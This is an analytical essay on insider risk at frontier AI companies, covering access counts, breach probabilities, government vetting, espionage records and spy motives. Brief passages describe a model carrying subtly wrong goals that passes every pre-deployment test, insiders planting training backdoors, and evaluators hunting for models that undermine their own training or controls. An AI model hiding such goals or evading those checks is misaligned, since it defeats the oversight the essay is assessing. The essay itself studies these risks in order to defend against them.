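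*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defends the analogy on different grounds. It calls the comparison "precise" for a sincere employee who has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. Such a person passes every check and does good work until an unusual situation exposes the difference. The survey then says that no test before deployment can detect a model like this, but that follows only because it defines the threat as a model that passes such tests. The risk depends on how many real models fit that definition, which the definition itself cannot establish.

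### The facts in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions, and a company could at least begin to measure the answers.

1. How many people, including contractors, can use an unreleased model, and with what permissions? The trusted-insider argument needs this number to be small for the versions with the fewest safeguards.
2. How often do vetted people with similar access betray their employer, make a serious mistake or lose control of an account? At one betrayal per 100,000 people a year, a company with 1,000 users could expect to wait a century for the first. At one per 1,000, it should expect one every year.
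3. How much more harm could an insider do with the internal model than with public ones? If the difference is small, even a disloyal employee adds little risk.
4. How much of an agent's work does a person read before it takes effect, and how often does that person recognise a harmful action? Trusted users can restrain a model only if both figures are high.
5. How often do internal models do harm that nobody asked for, how severe is it, and do copies fail together? If such harm is rare and minor, user intent is close to the right thing to measure. If it is frequent or severe, a company could trust every one of its users and still run a large risk.

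## How many people can use unreleased models

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took both figures from Anthropic's share-offering filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A staff of 5,300 is tiny compared with the millions of people who use a public model, but far too large for everyone to know everyone else. Even if nobody had left, more than four in five of those employees would have joined since the start of 2025. The trusted-insider argument relies on colleagues to notice when someone changes, and they will struggle to do that with someone who joined recently.

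A company's headcount is a poor guide to how many people can use its unreleased models. The company can keep a model from most of its staff, as Anthropic did for 24 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, and it can also give people outside the company access.

### People outside the payroll

Contractors can outnumber employees several times over. Roughly 50,000 vendor workers used Claude without its biological-weapons filters over eleven months, more than nine times the 5,300 people Anthropic employed on a single day this September. The ratio at any one moment was probably lower, because the 50,000 includes everyone who had access at any point in those months. The total is still the better figure for assessing misuse, because each of those workers had a chance to misuse the model.

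Nothing suggests that these workers could access the model's weights. Even without the filters, the model was presumably still trained to refuse harmful requests, so they were not using a helpful-only version. Some may have used versions that no customer had, since their feedback helped improve the models. If a regulator had asked Anthropic in February 2026 how many people could use Claude without those filters, its answer would probably have been too low by tens of thousands, because the company had overlooked the platforms these workers used.

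Outside testers add far fewer people. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will assess its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study models during training, testing and internal use, under agreed limits on access. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

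People disagree about how much access independent evaluators should have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving them much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. In the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The depth of access has little effect on the number of insiders, and adding six people to several thousand barely changes the odds of a betrayal. The evaluators may lower the overall risk if they find a flaw that the staff have missed.

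People who have early access through partner organisations are harder to count. Each organisation that received Mythos Preview presumably decided which of its staff would use it. A developer can therefore know how many partners it has without knowing how many people use their accounts.

A developer that rents computing power from a cloud supplier keeps its model's weights on machines that the supplier owns and maintains. The supplier's technicians may have no login for the model but may be able to get at the hardware or control the servers the model runs on. Encryption and divided permissions can reduce the number of technicians who could obtain a usable copy, perhaps to almost none, but counting the developer's own staff doesn't show whether this has happened.

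### What each kind of access allows

Delaney and colleagues want companies to count the people in each access tier: those who can send a model requests, those who can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) and those who can reach its weights. The count would include people who can reach the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company might easily guard less carefully than its newest ones.

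| Access | What a person can do | Main harm it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an unreleased model | Send requests and run agents with the ordinary safeguards on | Misuse that gets past those safeguards |
| Use of a helpful-only version | Get answers without refusals | Help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Changes to training | Fine-tune the model or alter its training data | A planted backdoor, or a model without its safeguards |
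| Access to the weights | Copy the model | Theft, after which the developer has no control over its use |

These groups overlap only partly. A contractor who tests for weaknesses may use a helpful-only version all day but be unable to change any training code. An engineer who keeps the servers running may be able to copy the weights but have no reason to send the model a request. Adding up the groups counts some people twice, and a company should worry about those people most, because someone who can both change a model's training and edit the tests that check it could plant a flaw and hide it.

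### Who could read OpenAI's code

Some insiders can also see source code, and at OpenAI that access has been broad. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that anyone there who could open its code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, November 2026). The report attributes this to OpenAI's practice of storing most of its code in one shared repository, known as a monorepo. A monorepo makes it easier to work across projects (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*), but it does not isolate them from one another as separate repositories do.

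Some staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and they took their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Several came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They also worried that a determined person might find crucial information in research documents on GitHub and Slack.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Another person said that in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure.

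Both accounts can be true. The sources are anonymous and partly describe the past, but OpenAI's reply says only that the shared repository leaves out "much" of the most sensitive work. A great many people could still have read what was in it, possibly including some of that work. Most likely, a large group could learn how OpenAI's projects worked and a much smaller group could copy a finished model, so a count of the company's insiders needs a figure for each.

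The repository used to be protected partly by its density and complexity, which may have put off people who wanted to steal from it, but an AI agent can now search that much material quickly. OpenAI (2026) describes a "staggering" rise in the repository's size and in the demands on it over the past year, and built a new storage system to cope with the amount of development that its coding agent, Codex, makes possible. Agents often work with the permissions of the employee who starts them, so a group of 500 people may have thousands of agents reading and writing on its behalf. Plumb reports that outside researchers reached the repository through one employee's compromised account.

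### The chance of at least one bad act

The number of people matters because a company can suffer serious harm if only one of them betrays it. Let p be the chance that a given person commits a particular bad act in a year. The chance that this person doesn't is 1 − p. For N people who act independently, the chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one bad act is therefore:

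1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 10,000, the result is about 0.5% for 50 people, 5% for 500 and 39% for 5,000. Other values of p give very different answers:

| People with access | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 500 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% |

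The same percentages recur along the diagonals because, when p is small, the result depends almost entirely on N × p. Making a group ten times smaller therefore lowers the risk as much as making its members ten times more trustworthy, and it is much easier. A company can cut a group from 500 people to 50 in an afternoon by changing permissions, but it can't quickly make its staff more trustworthy and has little way of knowing whether it has succeeded.

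The risk rises as more people get access, even if nobody becomes less honest. If each person's yearly chance of a bad act, p, is 1 in 10,000, Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 would have had a 9% chance of at least one bad act in a year, and its 5,300 employees in September would have a 41% chance. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, p must be below about 1 in 530,000 if 5,300 people have access, or about 1 in 5,000 if 50 do.

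If a company always has a newer model in-house, the chance over a year is still 39% at the same p, even if each model stays unreleased for only a few weeks. A defender might point to the lower chance for a single model, which is about 6% if 5,000 people have access for six weeks. But another six weeks starts each time the company releases a model, so the risk accumulates over the year.

### Why the act has to be specified

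These percentages mean little unless the bad act is specified. Stealing a document can take a few minutes and no special skill. The motive may be ordinary, such as a better job, a grievance or money, and a thief can persuade himself that nobody will be hurt. Someone attempting mass harm has to want strangers to die, keep wanting it through weeks or months of preparation, and accept that they will probably never return to an ordinary life. Very few people meet all of those conditions. Federal agents have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, but no comparable case of mass harm is publicly known.

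Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 for taking a confidential document and 1 in 1,000,000 for attempting mass harm. Both values are invented, but a gap of that size is plausible. A company with 5,000 insiders should expect documents to be taken nearly every year, while its yearly chance of an attempt at mass harm is 0.5%. So 5,000 insiders may be few enough to keep the risk of mass harm low but far too many to keep documents confidential. For stealing weights, p is probably between these two values, because the motives resemble those for stealing documents but the theft is harder and the likely punishment worse.

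The contractor conversations that Anthropic searched give a rough check on the low end. Their upper limit of one attempt per 15,000 people per year puts a rough ceiling of 30% on the yearly chance of at least one attempt among 5,300 people. The true figure could be a hundred times lower, and an attempt might not succeed. Still, a 30% ceiling is too high to show that a workforce of that size is safe, and only much more evidence or a smaller group would lower it.

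### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives everyone the same p, but in reality people differ. For a given average, these differences hardly affect the chance of at least one bad act, but they do affect how much a company gains by restricting access. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has one agent among 5,000 employees, 50 of whom can reach the weights. If the company had picked the 50 at random, the agent would have a 1% chance of being among them. But the agent has a strong reason to spend two years getting assigned to that team, and a talented one might well succeed. Restricting access to 50 people therefore cuts the risk from opportunists roughly a hundredfold, but the risk from spies by much less.

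The formula also assumes that people act independently, which is doubtful. People recruit one another, and an unpopular decision can anger a whole department at once. If 5,000 people were split into 2,500 pairs whose members only committed bad acts together, and the average p for each person stayed at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one bad act would fall from 39% to 22%. Bad acts that cluster are therefore rarer than the formula implies, but they tend to be worse. For example, a pair can defeat a rule requiring two people to approve a sensitive action.

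A company can make N smaller with access tiers. Suppose all 5,000 employees can use its new model, 500 can use the helpful-only version and 50 can reach the weights. If p is 1 in 10,000 for each kind of abuse, the chances of at least one case in a year are 39%, 5% and 0.5%. Without tiers, all three would be 39%. Tiers are probably the best answer to the objection that a large company can't have few users, because even a large company can limit the dangerous kinds of access to a small group.

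Tiers work only if the company enforces them, which takes time. People change teams and keep their old permissions. A researcher who has to wait two days for approval will look for a colleague who already has it. According to AsiaOne, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. If he is right, companies will tend to let their smallest tiers grow.

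### The figures that would settle it

Delaney and colleagues recommend counts that would give an outsider most of the information needed. They want companies to update these counts in routine quarterly reports, even when a model's risks have not otherwise changed. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insider threats go beyond current industry practice, so companies evidently do not report these numbers routinely.

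To make the counts harder to misread, companies should report how many people had access at any point during the year as well as how many have it today. Those numbers can be far apart, as they were for Anthropic's contractors. The counts should include suppliers' and partners' staff, and show how many people have more than one kind of access. It would also help to know how many people with a permission had used it, since a company can remove unused permissions with almost no downside.

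The outside assessors now arriving at OpenAI are unlikely to produce these figures. Apollo Research will look for models that undermine their own training or controls, and Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors cover at least agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. These tasks all concern the model, which is reasonable if the model is the larger danger. But an assessor with employee-like access could also count the people on each permission list, which would probably take less time than any of the other work.

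Suppose such a count found that 40 people could access a company's model weights and 300 could use its helpful-only model. The premise that users are few would then hold for the most dangerous kinds of access, even if every employee used the new model daily. If including contractors raised the helpful-only count into the thousands, the company could no longer rely on having few users and would have to show that p is very low.

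## How well vetting prevents betrayal

The US government vets the people it trusts with secrets more thoroughly than AI companies appear to vet theirs, and researchers have studied the failures of government vetting for decades. If vetting can keep p, an insider's yearly chance of a bad act, very low, that should be visible in the government's record. Betrayal is rare among people with security clearances, but it is harder to say how much of that is due to vetting, because most known spies had passed the checks.

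### How a security clearance works

A security clearance is a decision that a person may see classified information up to a given level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes 85% of these decisions for the federal government. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, a government agency must first sponsor the applicant, who fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Investigators then search the records of courts, police, employers, schools and creditors. They may also interview the applicant and the applicant's friends, colleagues, landlords and neighbours.

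Trained officials called adjudicators compare the results with standard guidelines, according to DCSA's *Adjudications*. The thirteen guidelines cover matters such as debt, drug use, crime and foreign influence. An old arrest or a large debt doesn't automatically lead to refusal, because adjudicators consider how serious and how recent the problem was and whether it is likely to recur. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. Applicants who are refused can appeal, and an employer can ask for another review after a year.

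For decades the government repeated the investigation at fixed intervals, typically every five years for Top Secret. Someone who ran into trouble a month after one check could go unnoticed until the next. Continuous vetting is meant to close that gap by having computers search criminal, terrorism and financial databases, along with public records, at any time while a person holds a clearance. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*, when a search produces an alert, DCSA decides whether it is valid, investigators gather the facts, and the person may get help with the problem or lose the clearance.

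The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting by October 2021 (Reff, *DCSA Enrolls U.S. Security Clearance Holders in Continuous Vetting Program*, 2021). About 4.18 million federal employees and contractors are under continuous vetting, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees the vetting reform, still rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are running late.

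*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people per quarter. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would get about 57 alerts a quarter, and presumably almost none of them would involve betrayal. The databases also contain only what leaves a record, such as an arrest or an unpaid loan, so they won't show a grievance or a quiet conversation with a foreign official.

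### Most known spies had clearances

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has kept a database of American spies since the 1980s. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used it to study 209 people. Courts had convicted most of them of espionage or a related crime. The rest, against whom the evidence was clear, include people who defected, died before trial or received immunity.

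| Began spying | People | Held a clearance at the time | Held none | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 1 |
| Total | 209 | 138 | 62 | 9 |

About two-thirds of them had a clearance when they began. Many of the others depended on access that the government had granted to someone. Of the 62 without a clearance, 22 relied on an accomplice's access or memory, and 12 used what they remembered or had kept from an earlier job. Together with the 138 who had a clearance, those 34 make up 82% of the total.

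The figures show that vetting lets some spies through, but they are only limited evidence that it works badly. Most spies would have clearances even if vetting worked superbly, because people without clearances rarely have secrets to sell, just as most people who embezzle from banks work in banks. Judging how well vetting works also requires knowing how many people passed the same checks and stayed loyal, and how many would-be spies the checks turned away.

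### Intent usually comes later

A check at hiring cannot detect an intention to betray that forms later. Fischer, in *Espionage*, describes Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 convicted or admitted spies, most of them in prison. None had entered a position of trust intending to betray it. The interviews have weaknesses as evidence, because the questions varied between offenders and a prisoner has reason to claim that the intention came later. But Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, similarly concludes that a new recruit may be hiding an intention to spy, but that the intention more commonly develops from later circumstances. The ages in Herbig's sample also fit this view. Just over half of the people who began spying after 1990 were at least 40, an age when most people have been working for years.

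However, vetting has missed some serious cases in which people already intended to spy when they were hired. Cuba's intelligence service recruited Marta Velazquez as a graduate student in 1983, six years before she started a series of jobs as a lawyer in US government agencies. She brought in another student, Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and reported to Havana for about 17 years. Cuba also told Kendall Myers, whom it had already recruited, to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets, and he found one at the State Department.

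Repeating the checks gives investigators another chance to catch a spy, but a spy can pass those too. James Hall, an army warrant officer, sold documents to the Soviet and East German intelligence services for seven years. In that time he passed two reinvestigations of his Top Secret clearance, despite a lavish lifestyle he explained with conflicting stories.

### Four ways vetting has failed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991 while he was still spying.

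The FBI did little to check Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, with breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. It never gave him a polygraph in his 25-year career, having decided early on that he could be trusted.

The case of Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a vast collection of National Security Agency documents in 2013, exposed a weakness in the use of contractors for background checks. USIS, a private contractor, had carried out his most recent reinvestigation in 2011. It was then the government's main supplier of background checks, and a fraud lawsuit accused it of submitting thousands that were incomplete or not properly reviewed. The company and its parent settled for $30 million in 2015 without admitting fault, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Government security clearances continue to drop backlogs remain*. Even a flawless check in 2011 might have missed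 Snowden, because he first contacted journalists more than a year later.

Vetting can fail when people who see warning signs don't report them. Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. His supervisors saw him taking notes on intelligence he had no need to read and told him to stop, but they did not fully inform the security officials who could have cut off his access. PERSEREC calls this kind of underreporting a well-known problem in defence vetting. Jeffrey Carney, an air force sergeant who spied for East Germany in the 1980s, recalled that people twice walked in while he was photographing secret documents, apologised for disturbing him and left.

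That last failure matters most for an AI company, because the trusted-insider argument expects colleagues to notice a change in someone. Teixeira's colleagues noticed but didn't turn in a person they worked with every day, and nothing suggests that engineers at a start-up would find it easier to report a colleague than airmen did.

### Nuclear plants and other guarded sites

Nuclear facilities combine background checks with guards, fences and alarms. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected cases in which this security failed. They found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They suspect insiders in the remaining thefts too, because nobody had noticed that the material was missing. Insiders also commit a large share of thefts from heavily guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. In one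 case of sabotage, the saboteur detonated explosives on the steel lid of a reactor's pressure vessel, apparently to make a point rather than to release radiation.

As with the spies, we can infer little about how often nuclear workers steal from the share of thefts that involve insiders. Where fences and guards are good, outsiders seldom succeed, so most of the thefts that do occur will involve insiders. Still, the thefts show that a vetted workforce cannot be left unsupervised, even behind good defences.

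Bunn and Sagan concluded from their cases that managers should not assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations, or that background checks will solve them. They also warned managers not to expect people to read warning signs correctly or follow security rules that get in the way of work, and not to rule out conspiracies. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her together, months after an army assault on Sikhism's holiest temple had given Sikh guards a possible grievance. She had refused to have the Sikh guards removed from her protection. The people who originally vetted the two men could not have anticipated the assault.

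Casinos and diamond mines handle some insider threats better than laboratories do, because they assume employees will steal and watch them accordingly. People in organisations with high morale and strong loyalty find that assumption insulting. AI companies, whose staff often believe their work is historically important, look much more like these organisations.

### Why screening flags so many loyal people

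Even a good test can flag far more loyal employees than betrayers when betrayers are rare. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 employees will one day betray it, and a test catches 80% of future betrayers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test would flag about 4 future betrayers and 250 loyal employees.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future betrayers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Everyone else | about 250 | about 4,745 | 4,995 |

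The test catches 4 of the 5 real threats and wrongly flags about 250 innocent people. Fewer than 2% of the people it flags are real threats, so if the company investigated all 254, it would spend almost all of its effort on loyal employees. If it dismissed them all, it would lose a twentieth of its staff.

A second test helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If it were just as accurate, it would again flag about 3 of the 4 betrayers but only 12 or 13 of the innocent people, so roughly one in five of the people flagged twice would be a betrayer. But two tests are rarely fully independent. For example, a calm liar who does well in an interview will probably do well on a polygraph too.

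These invented figures are more favorable to vetting than those in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviews the test that US security agencies use most. Its main example is a group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies. A polygraph set to catch 8 of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees, even with better accuracy than the committee thought likely in practice. Requiring stronger signs of deception before failing someone could reduce the false alarms to about 40, but then 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The committee warned that agencies might have to stall or sacrifice many loyal employees' careers to improve their chances of catching one threat.

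The National Research Council judged the evidence for the polygraph "scanty and scientifically weak". Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the committee, told reporters that belief in the test's accuracy went beyond the evidence. According to CBS News, he feared that overconfidence would lead agencies to neglect other precautions, such as periodic security reviews.

The example also assumes that all five future betrayers already show a detectable sign on the day of the test, which is usually not the case. The test can catch only 80% of those who do. If only one in five shows a sign at hiring, because the others have not yet formed the intention, the test catches 80% of 20%, or 16%, of future betrayers, which is fewer than one of the five. It still raises 250 false alarms. This is a strong argument for putting effort into checks after hiring, when more future betrayers may show signs,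 and into limiting what any one person can access.

### What the record leaves out

Known spies are very rare among people with clearances. In Herbig's sample, 138 people had clearances when they started spying, an average of 2 a year over 69 years. The Defense Department alone had 4.3 million clearance holders in 1985 and 2.1 million in 2000. Even if the total had averaged only 2 million, the rate would be one known new spy per million cleared people per year. At that rate, a company with 5,000 insiders would have a 0.5% chance of a case in a given year.

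The true rate must be higher, because Herbig's sample leaves out spies who were never caught or made public. It is probably most likely to miss the competent ones. In an earlier PERSEREC count that Fischer reports, the authorities caught 44% of volunteer spies before they passed anything on, but only 7% of recruited spies. If nine out of ten spies escaped notice, the chance for the same company would be about 5% a year. The sample also covers only espionage and related offences, so it doesn't show how often cleared people steal from an employer for other reasons.

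Vetting's successes are largely invisible, because someone the government turns away never gets the chance to spy, and someone who expects to fail may never apply. Nobody knows how many of these people would have done harm, and even the number of refusals is uncertain. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* compiles the published figures. In fiscal 2021 the main Defense Department office closed 836,461 cases and refused or revoked 1,810, or 0.22%, though the total includes decisions unrelated to clearances. The CIA refused 8.5% of new applicants in fiscal 2015. The FBI reported 0.1% that year, partly because it drops unsuitable applicants earlier and doesn't count them as refusals.

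Debt was by far the most common ground in the one published breakdown, appearing in 378 of 486 contractor refusals in 2017. Most people with debts would never sell a secret, so the government must be refusing many harmless applicants to exclude a few dangerous ones, which may be the right choice. But if the overall refusal rate is anywhere near 0.22%, vetting is lenient enough that it refuses only a small share of harmless applicants and clears most future betrayers.

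The low rate of known betrayal is therefore good evidence that p can be small among people like these, but weak evidence about why. The record of caught spies would look the same whether betrayal would have been five times as common without vetting or vetting made no difference and people rarely betray their country anyway, especially when they risk life in prison. Anthropic's search of its contractors' conversations points to the second explanation, since it found no clear misuse by a large group that the company hadn't vetted. An experiment could separate the two explanations, but no government will grant clearances at random. RUSI's commentary on AI insiders acknowledges that many personnel security customs have little solid evidence behind them.

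### What AI companies can check

AI companies publish little about how they vet their own staff. The visible parts look like ordinary corporate hiring. OpenAI's job advertisements mention a background check, and Anthropic has advertised jobs serving government customers that require a security clearance. A commercial check typically confirms a person's identity, past jobs and degrees, and searches for criminal convictions. An impostor using a real person's identity can pass one. The companies have said even less about whether they repeat the checks after hiring.

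An AI company can't put everyone through the US government's security clearance process. An agency has to sponsor each applicant for work that requires access to classified information, and with rare exceptions only US citizens qualify, which rules out a large part of the AI workforce.

A quick check is considerably less thorough than a full one. The government often starts with a quick check, and roughly 80% of the people it vets can begin work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Some contractors also receive a temporary clearance at that stage. Of the 486 contractors in the 2017 breakdown, 165 had received one before the final refusal. In 151 of those cases, the applicant had concealed a problem that the initial checks missed and the full investigation later found.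 These cases show that the first check can miss problems applicants choose not to mention, but not how often this happens, because they include only the checks that failed.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 exempts government agencies but bars most private employers from using lie detectors, with narrow exceptions such as the investigation of a specific theft. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that an estimated 400,000 workers a year had suffered after wrongly failing a test. Company staff who work on government contracts may still face government screening, according to IT World Canada.

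Given what the National Research Council found, an AI company loses little by not being able to use the polygraph, and other limits matter more. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer needs an applicant's written permission before buying a background report, and must warn the applicant before rejecting them because of it. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally forbids employers to ask about criminal history until they have made a conditional job offer. Federal law also prohibits discrimination by national origin. A company that turned away everyone with relatives in China would risk lawsuits, whereas government adjudicators routinely consider foreign relatives.

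A company can still repeat criminal-record checks with consent and ask staff to report approaches from foreign officials. It would do best to concentrate its most thorough checks on people about to join a sensitive access tier, such as the group with access to the model weights. A test that wrongly flags 5% of loyal people produces 250 false alarms in a workforce of 5,000 but only two or three in a group of 50, few enough to investigate each one properly.

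## Why insiders betray, and which motives apply at AI companies

Most known spies decided to betray their employer after they were hired, so a company that wants to keep p low has to know what changes people's minds. Intelligence officers usually answer with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. Charney traces the list to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Burkett writes that the average CIA recruiter would still give those four reasons for why people spy.

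### What the four motives leave out

Burkett thinks the list of motives is no longer useful because motives mix and change. In 1985 Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy hoping to avoid bankruptcy by selling secrets once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with him, paid him and then said that the KGB cared only about his safety and, to protect him, needed to know who might inform the CIA about him. Ames wrote down names and went on spying for nine years. He later said he had wanted the money because it showed that he "was not a failure", so his case could be classed under money or ego.

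Grievance doesn't fit the list well. Recruiters classify it as ego, but an officer passed over for promotion may want to hurt his employer more than he wants to feel important. Divided loyalty doesn't fit well either, because a person can help another country out of attachment to family or a homeland without holding any ideology.

Herbig sorts the motives of the 209 American spies in the PERSEREC study into seven categories instead of four. One is divided loyalties, which means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, so it includes ideology. Another is ingratiation, which means wanting to please someone.

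| Motive | Main motive, began 1947–1979 | Main motive, began 1980–1989 | Main motive, began 1990–2015 | Played any part, began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
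| People in the group | 68 | 74 | 67 | 67 |

Money was the main motive for 63% of those who began spying in the 1980s but only 37% of those who began after 1990, when divided loyalties were almost as common a main motive. Two-thirds of the post-1990 group had more than one motive, compared with about a third of the earliest group. Recognition was hardly ever the main motive, but it was one of the motives for more than a quarter of the post-1990 group.

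The trend is uncertain, partly because researchers judged each person's main motive from public sources, a judgment Herbig calls subjective. The later group also includes more leakers, export violators and thieves of trade secrets, which alone could change the mix of motives. In an earlier PERSEREC count, reported by The Washington Times (2008), 17 of the 37 spies who began after 1990 acted mainly from ideology or allegiance and 10 mainly for money. Once the sample had grown to 67, money was again the most common motive, by a narrow margin.

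### What comes before sabotage

Saboteurs have often just lost their jobs, unlike spies, who usually want to keep theirs. For *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), researchers from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases from 1996 to 2002 in which insiders attacked their organisation's computer systems or used them to harm someone. A specific event or series of events set off 92% of the attacks, most often a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%, and 59% of the attackers had already left the organisation.

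In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer resented his shrinking role in running a network he had built alone. He moved the company's critical software onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his co-workers, a hidden program he had planted deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

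In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, CERT researchers Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) then looked for a common sequence in the 30 best-documented cases. They found that every attacker had an unmet expectation, such as a promotion, a bonus or freedom to use the network as they liked. All but one had been through a stressful event, and all but one had behaved in ways that worried supervisors or colleagues before the attack. In 87% of the cases, the attacker took technical steps that the organisation missed, such as downloading hacking tools or setting up secret accounts.

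These figures describe only people who did attack. Moore and colleagues warn that their findings can't be generalised with confidence, and they had no comparison group of employees who missed a promotion and resented it but did not attack. A company that treated every disappointed engineer as a saboteur would have the same trouble with false alarms as one that relied on the polygraph.

The warning signs also differ by crime. A 2012 CERT study of the financial sector found that managers had identified only 17% of perpetrators as disgruntled, according to TechTarget's *IT sabotage*. For theft of intellectual property, CERT found two overlapping patterns, which it describes on InformIT, and a manager watching for anger could miss both. In one, a person acting mostly alone takes information to a new job or a side business. In the other, a leader recruits insiders for some larger plan.

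### How Saudi officials recruited Twitter employees

The closest precedent at a technology company involves two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleged in *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* that Saudi officials persuaded them in 2014 and 2015 to look up the email addresses, IP addresses and birth dates linked to certain accounts. Some of the account holders had criticised the Saudi royal family, and the information could have helped the Saudi government find them.

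Prosecutors said Abouammo, who managed media partnerships for the Middle East, received a $42,000 watch and two transfers of $100,000 each. Alzabarah's alleged motives were more mixed. Middle East Eye's *How Saudi Arabia infiltrated Twitter with bribes and bling* describes a note, later found by the FBI, in which he asked for a place in a Saudi official's charity and complained that nobody had helped with a matter involving his father. The day after Twitter's managers confronted him about his searches, he left the United States, resigning by email on the way, and he has never stood trial.

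In August 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiracy, one count of wire fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record, and acquitted him on five other fraud counts (U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*). An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but threw out his sentence of three and a half years because the trial judge had used an outdated measure to calculate the victims' losses (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024)). He left prison in June 2025.

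On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Abouammo's conviction for falsifying a record. He had made the fake invoice in Seattle, but prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco. The court sent the case back to the appeals court. The ruling left his foreign-agent and fraud convictions in place, according to Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

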